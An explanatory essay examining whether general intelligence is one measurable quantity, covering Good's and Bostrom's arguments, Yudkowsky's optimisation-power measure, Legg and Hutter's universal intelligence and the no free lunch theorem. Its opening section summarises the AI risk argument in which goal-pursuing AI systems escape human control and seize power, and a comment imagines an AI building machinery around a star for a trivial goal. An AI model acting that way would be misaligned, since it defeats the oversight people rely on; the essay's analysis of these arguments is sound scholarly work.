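# Is intelligence one general optimisation power? Spearman's g and the bottleneck objection

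## What "general intelligence" means in arguments about AI risk

General intelligence is the supposed ability of a person, an animal or a machine to do well at many kinds of mental task, as distinct from skill at one kind, such as chess or arithmetic. The phrase has two largely separate histories. Psychologists took it up in the early twentieth century to describe a pattern in people's scores on mental tests. Computer scientists and philosophers use it to describe a machine that they hope or fear someone will build, which could do almost any human mental task better than people can.

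The machine sense matters a great deal to arguments about existential risk (or "x-risk") from AI, the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control and bring about human extinction or something comparably bad. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022, AI Impacts) outlines the usual argument before criticising it. In that argument, developers build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, the goals turn out to be terrible from a human point of view, and the systems take control of the future, either very fast or by slowly gathering power and resources. In the slow version, the reason for expecting machines to gather more than people do is that they have "far greater intelligence". That reason only works if "greater" has a clear meaning when comparing a person with a machine.

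### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The best-known early version of the argument comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician and a colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it. Spread out, they run as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
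2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

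Between steps 3 and 4 the reader has to supply a repetition: the better machines design better ones still, and so on.

Step 1 doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Good compared the machine with people one activity at a time, so a machine could pass with a long list of unrelated skills, each far beyond anyone's. Step 2 picks out one of these skills, machine design. Step 3 is the first to rely on a single quantity, through the word "better". If the new machine is better only at designing machines, the chain can continue, but only skill at machine design grows along it, and nothing follows about winning an election or running a laboratory. If the new machine is better all round, Good needs a reason why the abilities should rise together. One can reply that the designer will aim at all-round improvement, which is reasonable, but "all-round improvement" is what needs a measure.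 In step 4 the single quantity is explicit, because intelligence explodes and the human amount of it is "left far behind".

Elsewhere in the paper, Good more openly treated intelligence as a quantity that more money could buy. A speaker on British television had said there was no need to build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence". He also cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being and added, presumably as a joke, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

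Yet in the same paper, when discussing chess players who use computers, Good credited the machine with greater speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with more imagination. That is an ability profile, a list of separate scores with no overall number. He thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and he expected the best intellectual work until then to come from people and machines working very closely together.

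### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

The usual name for this idea, "superintelligence", comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". On this definition, being far better than humans in one field does not make up for failing in several others.

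Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes human thinking "in virtually all domains of interest", the wording that most people now cite. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, quoted a similar phrase, which Bostrom admitted was vague, from a later chapter of the book. Wilks explained that the definition has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess.

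So far this repeats Good's step 1, which compares machines and humans domain by domain. Bostrom introduces a single quantity when he describes how a machine would get there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) collected the passages in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Bostrom placed the AI of 2014 far below a "human baseline" on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability. He imagined the machine rising to that baseline, then to the combined ability of all humanity, and finally to a level vastly beyond it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this a linear model, meaning that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They add that talk of an explosion needs such a model. Intelligence can shoot upwards on a graph over time only if its levels can be put in order.

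The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, from the effective altruism community, faults the book *Superintelligence* for not discussing the nature of intelligence at length.

### What a single scale would have to do

In this debate, a single scale is an ordering that ranks any two agents as more or less intelligent overall. Good contrasts calculation with imagination. With invented scores, a machine might get 9 for calculation and 3 for imagination, and a person 4 and 7. If the two abilities count equally, the machine ranks higher, 12 to 11. If imagination counts double, the person ranks higher, 18 to 15. Neither sum is mistaken, because the order depends on weights that somebody has to choose.

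Good's and Bostrom's definitions mostly avoid this problem. An agent that beats another in every domain ranks higher under any set of weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is positive. (Bostrom's "virtually" leaves a little of the problem in place, since someone must decide which exceptions are small enough to ignore.) But the definitions describe an end point, and the problem remains for any system short of it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, often within one domain. If they are right, the rankings of the systems people most want to compare will depend on the weights.

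Scales also differ in how much information they carry. The finishing order of a race shows who beat whom, but not by how much. Celsius temperatures also show the size of the gaps, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Weight has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one object twice as heavy as another.

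Writers on AI risk often need more than a ranking of minds by intelligence. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which criticises the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people, collects examples. The philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse, which compares gaps. Other authors have set the target at two or three orders of magnitude above the human level, which is a ratio. In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at 18. A growth rate in the usual sense treats a rise from 1 to 2 units as equal to a rise from 2 to 4, and that requires units and a zero. Thorstad was willing to grant the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument,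 but he still wanted to know what "intelligence" meant in the claim that machine intelligence had grown thirty-three-million-fold in fifty years.

Some kinds of improvement have obvious ratios. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide written for a discussion group on Bostrom's book, compares intelligence to baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Speed and number can double, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the quality of someone's thinking to double, and much of the interest is in quality.

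### Three readings of the phrase

People who say "general intelligence" can mean at least three different things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

One meaning is **cross-domain ability**, the capacity to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. An example is a friend who can sort out a dead boiler, a threatening letter from the tax office or a missed connection abroad, though she is an expert in none of these. This is the sense used in arguments about AI risk, and some theorists have tried to quantify it, for instance by estimating how improbable the outcome would have been without the agent's efforts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the concept but deny that it can be reduced to one number. Every agent succeeds in only some environments. People do badly in the deep sea and in interstellar space, and they can't work out a hundred digits of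 pi in their heads. Humans probably look fully general only on lists of tasks that humans drew up.

A second meaning is **a statistical factor in people's test scores**. Children who do well in vocabulary tend to do well in arithmetic too. Describing this precisely requires two ideas, variance and correlation. Here are five invented pupils' marks on two tests, each with an average mark of 6.

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Distance from average | Arithmetic | Distance from average | Product of distances |
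|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | −2 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Cal | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dee | 7 | +1 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| Eve | 8 | +2 | 7 | +1 | 2 |

Variance measures how spread out a set of scores is. It is the mean of the squared distances between each pupil's score and the average. For vocabulary that gives (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 2, and the variance for arithmetic is also 2. If all five pupils had scored 6, the variance would be zero.

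Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To calculate it, we multiply each pupil's two distances, as in the last column, and take the mean, which is 1.6. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two variances, which is 2, to get 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and −1 means one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The square of the correlation, here 0.64, is the share of the variance in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for.

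With many tests instead of two, psychologists can calculate one variable, called *g*, that summarises what all the scores have in common. It is a statistic about differences between people. If every pupil in the table got fifty extra marks on both tests, the variances and the correlation would not change. So we cannot infer from a pattern in human test scores alone how much more intelligent humans are than mice, or how much more intelligent a machine might be than humans.

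The last meaning is **a label for a bundle of separate skills**, much like the overall rating a car magazine builds from marks for comfort, fuel use, boot space and so on. The rating is useful, but a magazine with other priorities would rank the cars differently, and the rating doesn't cause any of the qualities it summarises. If intelligence is like this, "she solved it because she is intelligent" means little more than that she is good at solving such things.

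When talking about people, we easily treat the three senses as one, because someone who copes well with many situations may well have been good at tests too. A machine can be intelligent in one sense but not another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, and that this alone doesn't show they can deal with the range of situations that people deal with. Performance on the test puzzles may correlate with broader abilities in humans, but a system with a different design need not share that correlation.

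### Three questions to keep apart

Doubt about whether general intelligence is a coherent idea combines several separate doubts, and answering one of them settles less than people tend to assume.

A definition of cross-domain ability would have to say which goals and environments count and how much each counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that any formula yielding a precise score will have an equally plausible rival yielding a very different one. This objection applies to precise scores and does not rule out the looser claim that some agents can do far more kinds of things than others.

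Whether anything in minds or machines corresponds to general intelligence is a matter for evidence, and a definition can't settle it. One can define the sum of a person's height and bank balance, for example, without discovering anything about people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that humans come prepared for a number of specific intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism. They add that making out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex visual processing, and it is not at all clear that this belongs in the same construct as solving verbal puzzles.

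The risk arguments may depend less on the concept of general intelligence than their wording suggests. Thorstad, citing Chalmers, notes that it may be possible to restate the case for an intelligence explosion without the concept. A restated argument would still have to show that ability leads to power, and Grace doubts that individual intelligence does so even for humans. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day for a pot of water, and Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge, tools and trading partners that his society has built up. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with one another, so the point may not be reassuring. But on her account, a machine's power also depends on what people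 allow it to own and do, which even a well-defined intelligence score would not include.

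## Measuring optimisation power in bits

One way to measure cross-domain ability is to ignore how an agent thinks and ask how unlikely its results are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed such a measure in two blog posts. The earlier one, *Optimization* (2008), uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Very few arrangements of a Corolla's atoms make a vehicle, and fewer still make one that drivers would like at least as much as the real one. The process that produced the car therefore hit a tiny target in a huge space of possibilities, and Yudkowsky's "optimisation power" measures how small that target was.

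### The formula

The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, the agent's ranking of them, and a reference process, meaning whatever would have settled the matter if the agent had not. It then runs as follows:

1. Note the outcome that the agent achieved.
2. Collect every outcome that the agent ranks at least as high, including the achieved one.
3. Add up the probabilities of those outcomes under the reference process. If all outcomes are equally likely, this is just their share of the list.
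4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the total and drop the minus sign. The result is in bits.

Suppose a room has ten light switches, each up or down, which makes 1,024 arrangements. A tenant ranks them by how well they light the room and ends up with the fourth best. Someone setting the switches at random has a 4 in 1,024 chance of doing at least that well, which is 1 in 256, or 2 to the power −8. With that as the reference process, the tenant scores 8 bits. If the reference is instead a careless visitor who follows hints pencilled beside the switches and reaches one of the top four arrangements one time in eight, the same result scores only 3 bits.

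Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits corresponds to about one chance in a million. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the raw numbers soon become unmanageable. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the second post, he noted that you would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. If a tenant scores 8 bits in one room and 3 in another, and the rooms are independent, the chance of doing at least as well in both is 1/256 × 1/8 = 1/2,048, or 11 bits.

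Growth rates and ratios of intelligence require a measure with a unit and a zero, and bits have both. But the zero is oddly placed, because an agent scores 0 bits only if it gets the worst outcome on the list. Setting the ten switches at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a small positive score is not evidence that the agent was optimising.

### Three choices behind every score

The pencilled hints show how much the measure depends on the reference process. Yudkowsky described this process as what we would expect if no optimisation process were around. He also noticed that people implicitly use themselves as the reference. A solution that is obvious to any adult seems probable to them, so it earns no credit, although a chimpanzee might never find it. He thought this was one reason people kept saying that AI had made no progress. They compared programs with humans, and everything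 below human level looked equally stupid.

In practice, there is often no agreed answer to what would have happened otherwise. One reader of a later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, thought that finding the right default probabilities was nearly the whole problem. For example, a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert. To include that difference in the reference process, one must already know which things are hard to get where, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine.

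The preference ranking matters just as much. Thirty coin tosses produce a sequence with a probability of about one in a billion. If we suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, we must credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected in response to *Optimization* that without some limit on the preferences we consider, we could explain any behaviour as the pursuit of something. Yudkowsky answered with a compression test, under which we credit a system with a goal only if describing the goal, and how good the system is at reaching it, shortens our overall description of what happens. Naming the coin sequence as a goal takes as many symbols as the sequence itself and so explains nothing, whereas "it wants to win at chess" is short and lets us predict the results of many games.

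Even when a ranking of outcomes matches an agent's actual preferences, the measure can produce strange comparisons between agents that want different things. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads. It might vaporise the coin and then build machinery around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone. It would still score only about one bit, because half of all tosses would have satisfied it anyway.

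The score also depends on how we list the outcomes. Some changes to the list leave it the same. If we add an eleventh switch that isn't wired to anything, there are 2,048 arrangements, of which eight are at least as good as the tenant's, so the score is still 8 bits. But if we describe the same room only as "dark", "dim" or "bright" and treat these as equally likely, the tenant can score at most 1.6 bits. Adding bad outcomes can also raise the score without making the task harder. A program whose goal is to print the smallest number it can will print zero. This scores 33 bits on a ten-digit display, where zero is one of ten billion outcomes, and 66 bits on a twenty-digit display.

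### Small targets that are easy to hit

The number-printing program is an example of a more general problem that Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded DeepMind, raised in the comments on *Optimization*. We can't tell how hard a target is to find from its size. In a huge but smooth space, where every step uphill leads towards the summit, a very simple program can find the best point. In a much smaller space with no such slope, or with misleading ones, a much larger target may be practically impossible to find. Legg argued that if bits measured the power of a mind, a trivial algorithm on modest hardware could count as a very powerful mind.

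Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits as output. In the first, every digit must match its neighbours. Only two outputs qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the digits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet composing a song is harder than the first task, which takes only a few lines of code.

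Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we see the pattern at once and can imagine the short program. A searcher that could only submit random guesses to a sealed tester would find it harder than the song. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because real agents seldom search by random guessing, and we want to know how they manage without it. Yudkowsky's better reply distinguished how difficult a problem feels, how much optimisation power went into the result, and how intelligent the solver was. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, exerted optimisation power afresh in every game, while its programmers made their effort once. He said explicitly that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in an arbitrary domain. The number of bits therefore describes an outcome in the world, and we need more information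 to describe the mind that produced it.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's first addition was to account for the resources used. Without this, as the commenter Tim Tyler noted, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. Natural selection would also seem highly intelligent, since it produced butterflies, which nobody can yet build, but it took billions of years and a planet full of organisms. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky therefore suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, and called intelligence "efficient optimization". He had heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and thought these resources should lower the score rather than raise it.

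Yudkowsky's second addition was breadth, which gave the full phrase "efficient cross-domain optimization". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted it in their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, defining intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimisation of the world according to its preferences. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained the phrase in three steps. Optimisation is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering, as Deep Blue does on a chessboard. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue, and also from bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but an engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes human engineering from natural selection, which also works across domains but far more slowly.

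Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense. The problem shows up in a searcher that tries arrangements at random and keeps the best. It needs roughly a trillion tries to reach 40 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of tries, so two trillion tries get it to about 41. Its bits per try have almost halved although its method is the same, so by this measure, giving an agent more time makes it less intelligent.

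Hanson proposed a production function, which economists use to relate output to inputs, such as a farm's harvest to its land, labour and fertiliser. For a mind, the output would be performance on a particular task, and the inputs would include time, memory, data and features of the mind's design. One could then ask how much performance rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. This approach can also describe the random searcher, whose performance curve flattens as the number of tries grows. Hanson did not think the approach was easy, because someone has to group many different tasks and inputs into a few sensible categories and then decide which features count as intelligence.

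Yudkowsky answered in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, also from 2008. He granted that his division was "handwaving" and gave a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computer operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed. He also questioned the inputs to production functions. Economists can compare wheat with tractors because markets set prices for both. A new hypothesis or a drug design has no ready price, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and an observer who meets an unfamiliar mind doesn't know how it values anything. Nor can one use market prices to judge how intelligent the whole economy is, because the prices are part of what one would be judging.

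He also asked whether comparing small changes in output and input was really less naive than dividing total output by total input. It is, at least for the random searcher, because the searcher's returns fall without any loss of skill, and a single ratio would make it look less skilled. His worry about prices is harder to answer.

In the same post Yudkowsky allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering instead of a single scale. One mind would rank above another if it did better with the same resources, but many pairs of minds could not be ranked. By 2013 he also doubted that bits would help to forecast an intelligence explosion, because the narrowness of a target "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". Archaeologists cannot measure a hand axe in bits, for example. He suggested that it might be better, for posing the question, to describe intelligence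 loosely as whatever in brains can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

### Why the formula does not measure breadth

The formula has no term for "cross-domain". In a version of the light-switch example with two unconnected rooms, a specialist and a generalist each control both rooms, and each room has 1,024 possible arrangements. The specialist gets the fourth best arrangement in one room and the worst in the other, for 8 bits and 0. The generalist gets the sixty-fourth best in both, for 4 bits in each. If we count only outcomes at least as good in both rooms as the one achieved, both agents score 8 bits in total.

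One might reply that a sensible agent would not rank outcomes that way, since it would accept slightly worse lighting in one room for much better lighting in the other. We can therefore score each arrangement from 0 (worst) to 1,023 (best) and try two other ways of combining the rooms.

| How results in the two rooms combine | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good in both rooms | 8.0 bits | 8.0 bits |
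| Sum of the two scores | 1.0 bits | 7.0 bits |
| Better of the two scores | 7.0 bits | 3.0 bits |

If results are ranked by the sum across both rooms, about half of all possible results are at least as good as the specialist's, and the generalist wins easily. If they are ranked by the better room alone, perhaps because the owner will use only one, the specialist wins. The agents do the same things in both cases, so the formula gives breadth a higher score only when the ranking favours it.

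Adding up an agent's bits over its lifetime doesn't measure generality, because repetition counts as much as variety. A chess program that wins a thousand separate games scores a thousand times the bits of one win but is no more versatile. Measuring generality would require testing the agent in many domains and weighting the results, and the bit formula has no term for those weights.

### Measures that use utilities and probabilities

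A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better, but not by how much. A utility function includes the size of the difference by assigning each outcome a number, so that an agent facing uncertain results prefers the action with the highest average utility. Yudkowsky saw that these numbers are awkward for comparing minds because they have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves every choice the same. He avoided the problem by using rankings, but a ranking alone doesn't always determine which action is best when outcomes are uncertain.

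*Optimisation Measures* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which averaging the bits gives the worse of two actions a higher score. Three outcomes, with utilities 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the middle outcome, and the other is a coin toss between the worst and the best. The agent should prefer the guarantee, because its utility is 3 and the toss averages 2. But the guarantee scores 0.58 bits and the toss averages 0.79.

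Yudkowsky had sketched a repair in 2008. When results are uncertain and the agent's utilities are known, one can rank plans by expected utility and ask what share of all possible plans would do at least as well. The guarantee then scores higher than the coin toss. But this method requires a definition of the possible plans and a way to count them, and the observer needs the right probabilities. Yudkowsky warned that a mind with better judgement than the observer's would look weaker than it was, and that the observer could recognise this if the mind's results kept beating expectations.

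*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a LessWrong post, reviews other ways to include utilities. Coming second out of three should surely count for more when second place is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. One idea is to measure every utility from the worst outcome upwards, then calculate what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the score, but the worst outcome can distort it even when that outcome has no chance of happening. With three equally likely outcomes whose utilities are 0, 3 and 4, the best scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises that score to 1.58, almost exactly what the original ranking formula would give. Such an outcome pushes scores back towards that formula, rather than as low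 as one likes, as the post claims, but either way an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

A construction by the researcher John Wentworth turns maximising expected utility into minimising the average length of a coded message. This gives a measure in bits, but mattmacdermott showed that each extra bit is just an extra unit of utility, so multiplying the utilities by ten also multiplies the optimisation power by ten.

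*Optimisation Measures* then sets out six conditions that a good measure should meet. Small changes in probabilities or utilities should cause only small changes in the score. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should not change the score, and neither should adding a constant to them. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero, and an action with higher expected utility should score higher. If an agent picks between two actions by lottery, its score should be the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each. Yudkowsky's formula meets three of these conditions, those on multiplication, addition and lotteries.

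A measure can meet all six conditions, but the post proves that any such measure is just expected utility with the zero set at the default and some choice of unit. For example, one could divide the gain over the default by the gap between two chosen outcomes. That would fail the informal seventh condition, that a measure be interesting and not weird. A cleverer choice of unit could still bring some new insight, but the post presents the proof as fairly strong evidence against finding one.

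Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the condition on lotteries. Under his proposal, an action's score is the smallest disturbance to the default probabilities that would give an expected result at least as good. The post measures disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a lamp comes on half the time by default, an agent that raises this to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and one that raises it to 99% scores 2.33. Yudkowsky's averages would be 0.90 and 0.99. Garrabrant's version meets the other five conditions and gives much more credit for reliability, perhaps too much. In the form the post uses, guaranteeing the best outcome scores infinity whenever the default could have missed it, so a perfectly reliable lamp switch would get the same score as a machine that never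 fails at any task.

A commenter doubted that a measure of optimisation should follow expected utility. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The conditions then require the job to score higher, although getting away with the robbery is presumably harder. Someone replied that we may only want to credit useful optimisation. If so, the word "power" had covered two separate quantities, how hard a result was to bring about and how much the agent gained by it.

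All these later measures apply to a single choice among one set of outcomes, so they handle gambles better but do not improve the treatment of breadth. The post names scores for a sequence of separate tasks as the most promising next step, but does not work out how to combine them.

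## Scoring an agent across all environments

Shane Legg, who objected that small targets can be easy to hit, had already worked with Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, on a definition of intelligence that emphasises breadth. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this as a formula.

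### Rewards, programs and weights

In their model, an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the player guesses whether there will be no heads, one or two. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, so the player should always guess one. If they are biased, another guess may do better, and an intelligent player will eventually notice and switch. Most games, puzzles and jobs fit this format. Nobody has to explain the goal to the agent, because it can work it out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

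Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so the rewards in the coin game would have to shrink as it went on. An agent's score in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in an overall score. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its fifth term is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, which in effect rewards people for using Occam's razor.

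To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because no much shorter program will print it. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that describes how it responds to the agent. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight:

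Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that stays within the reward cap and whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so environments can include random events such as dice rolls and coin flips. The total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has 1/1,024.

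Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and K is uncomputable. To show that a 500-bit program is the shortest that produces a given output, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell us which will eventually stop with the right output. Legg and Hutter therefore offered a definition and left the design of a test for later. They suggested testing an agent on a random sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

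Some agents can be compared without exact scores. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one environment with a small weight and badly in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action, usually repeats the best action and tries a random one a tenth of the time. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter weren't sure how well people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might already be competitive with people.

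The score gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe, and running a hospital has no short description. Even if the shortest program for it had only 1,000 bits, its weight would be less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰, so an agent that was brilliant at running hospitals would gain practically nothing from that skill alone. Legg and Hutter answer that a very high score requires an agent to do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Such an agent would be formidable, but the score is much less helpful for comparing two agents that are both far from the top.

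### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the formula assumes a reference machine, a particular universal computer that runs all the programs. Choosing this machine is much like choosing a programming language. If a language has a built-in command for card games, card games have short programs and count for more in the score.

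Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, with these invented scores:

| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 (K = 1) | 1/2 (K = 1) |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 (K = 2) | 1/8 (K = 3) |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 (K = 3) | 1/16 (K = 4) |

On machine 1, agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.55, so B is more intelligent. On machine 2, A scores about 0.49 and B scores 0.40, so A is more intelligent. The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed, because two of the programs are one bit longer on machine 2.

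The standard answer to this kind of problem is that changing the universal machine has a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity, K. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines can add no more to K than the translator's length. A hundred extra bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a large file. But K is an exponent in the formula for universal intelligence, so a hundred bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as people chose between simple machines.

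Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how large the effect can be. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* proves that for some reference machines AIXI scores close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. One construction requires knowing only AIXI's first action. It uses an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent starts with that action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. A reference machine can be designed to give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so AIXI scores at most 0.001 and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. This design reduces the weight of every other environment by a factor of a thousand, which is equivalent to making its program about ten bits longer.

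They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the right machine is chosen. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built around a machine that gives this environment enough weight will follow the routine for as long as it expects a modest reward from doing so, because it expects to lose all future reward if it departs. When that AIXI is scored with the original machine, its score can be close to the minimum.

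This doesn't happen when a system only has to predict. A predictor with a badly chosen machine makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, and it sees the right answers whatever it guesses. An agent learns only about what it tries, so a bad starting assumption can keep it from ever finding the evidence against it.

Leike and Hutter called these machines unnatural, and their proofs don't establish whether two ordinary programming languages would rank real systems very differently. But nobody had a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One can require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then one has to justify the choice of standard. They concluded that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective".

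Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, universal intelligence would not support talk of minds thousands of times more intelligent than ours. The measure has units and a zero, but every score lies between 0 and 1. If a person scored 0.2, no agent could score more than five times as much. Leike and Hutter mention a natural-looking choice of weights under which an agent that acts at random scores one half, so no agent could be twice as intelligent as a random one.

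### The no free lunch theorem

People sometimes cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, as mathematical proof that general intelligence is impossible. The theorem compares methods that search a finite set of places, each with some value, and never look in the same place twice. All such methods, including random search, do equally well when their results are averaged over every possible way of assigning values to the places, with each way counted equally.

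A row of three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, which makes eight arrangements. If all eight count equally, then whatever a searcher has found so far, each unopened box holds a coin in exactly half of the remaining arrangements, so no order of opening them is better than another. But if there are always two coins, in neighbouring boxes, only two arrangements are possible, coin–coin–empty and empty–coin–coin. A searcher who starts in the middle then finds a coin on the first opening, while one who works from left to right needs 1.5 openings on average.

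The theorem therefore depends on equal weighting. When there are many places, most assignments of values have no pattern, so the average describes a world in which an agent can learn almost nothing from experience. In our world, food tends to be where it was yesterday, and a method that uses such patterns can beat one that doesn't across a huge range of problems. Legg and Hutter replied to critics that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, since they weight environments by simplicity. They accepted that some related theorem might limit the agents that real computers can run, but knew of none.

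The theorem does rule out a method that is better than others whatever the world is like. A method has an advantage only when its assumptions fit the problems it is applied to, so "general" always means general over some class of problems, though that class can be enormous.

### Whether any weighting is non-arbitrary

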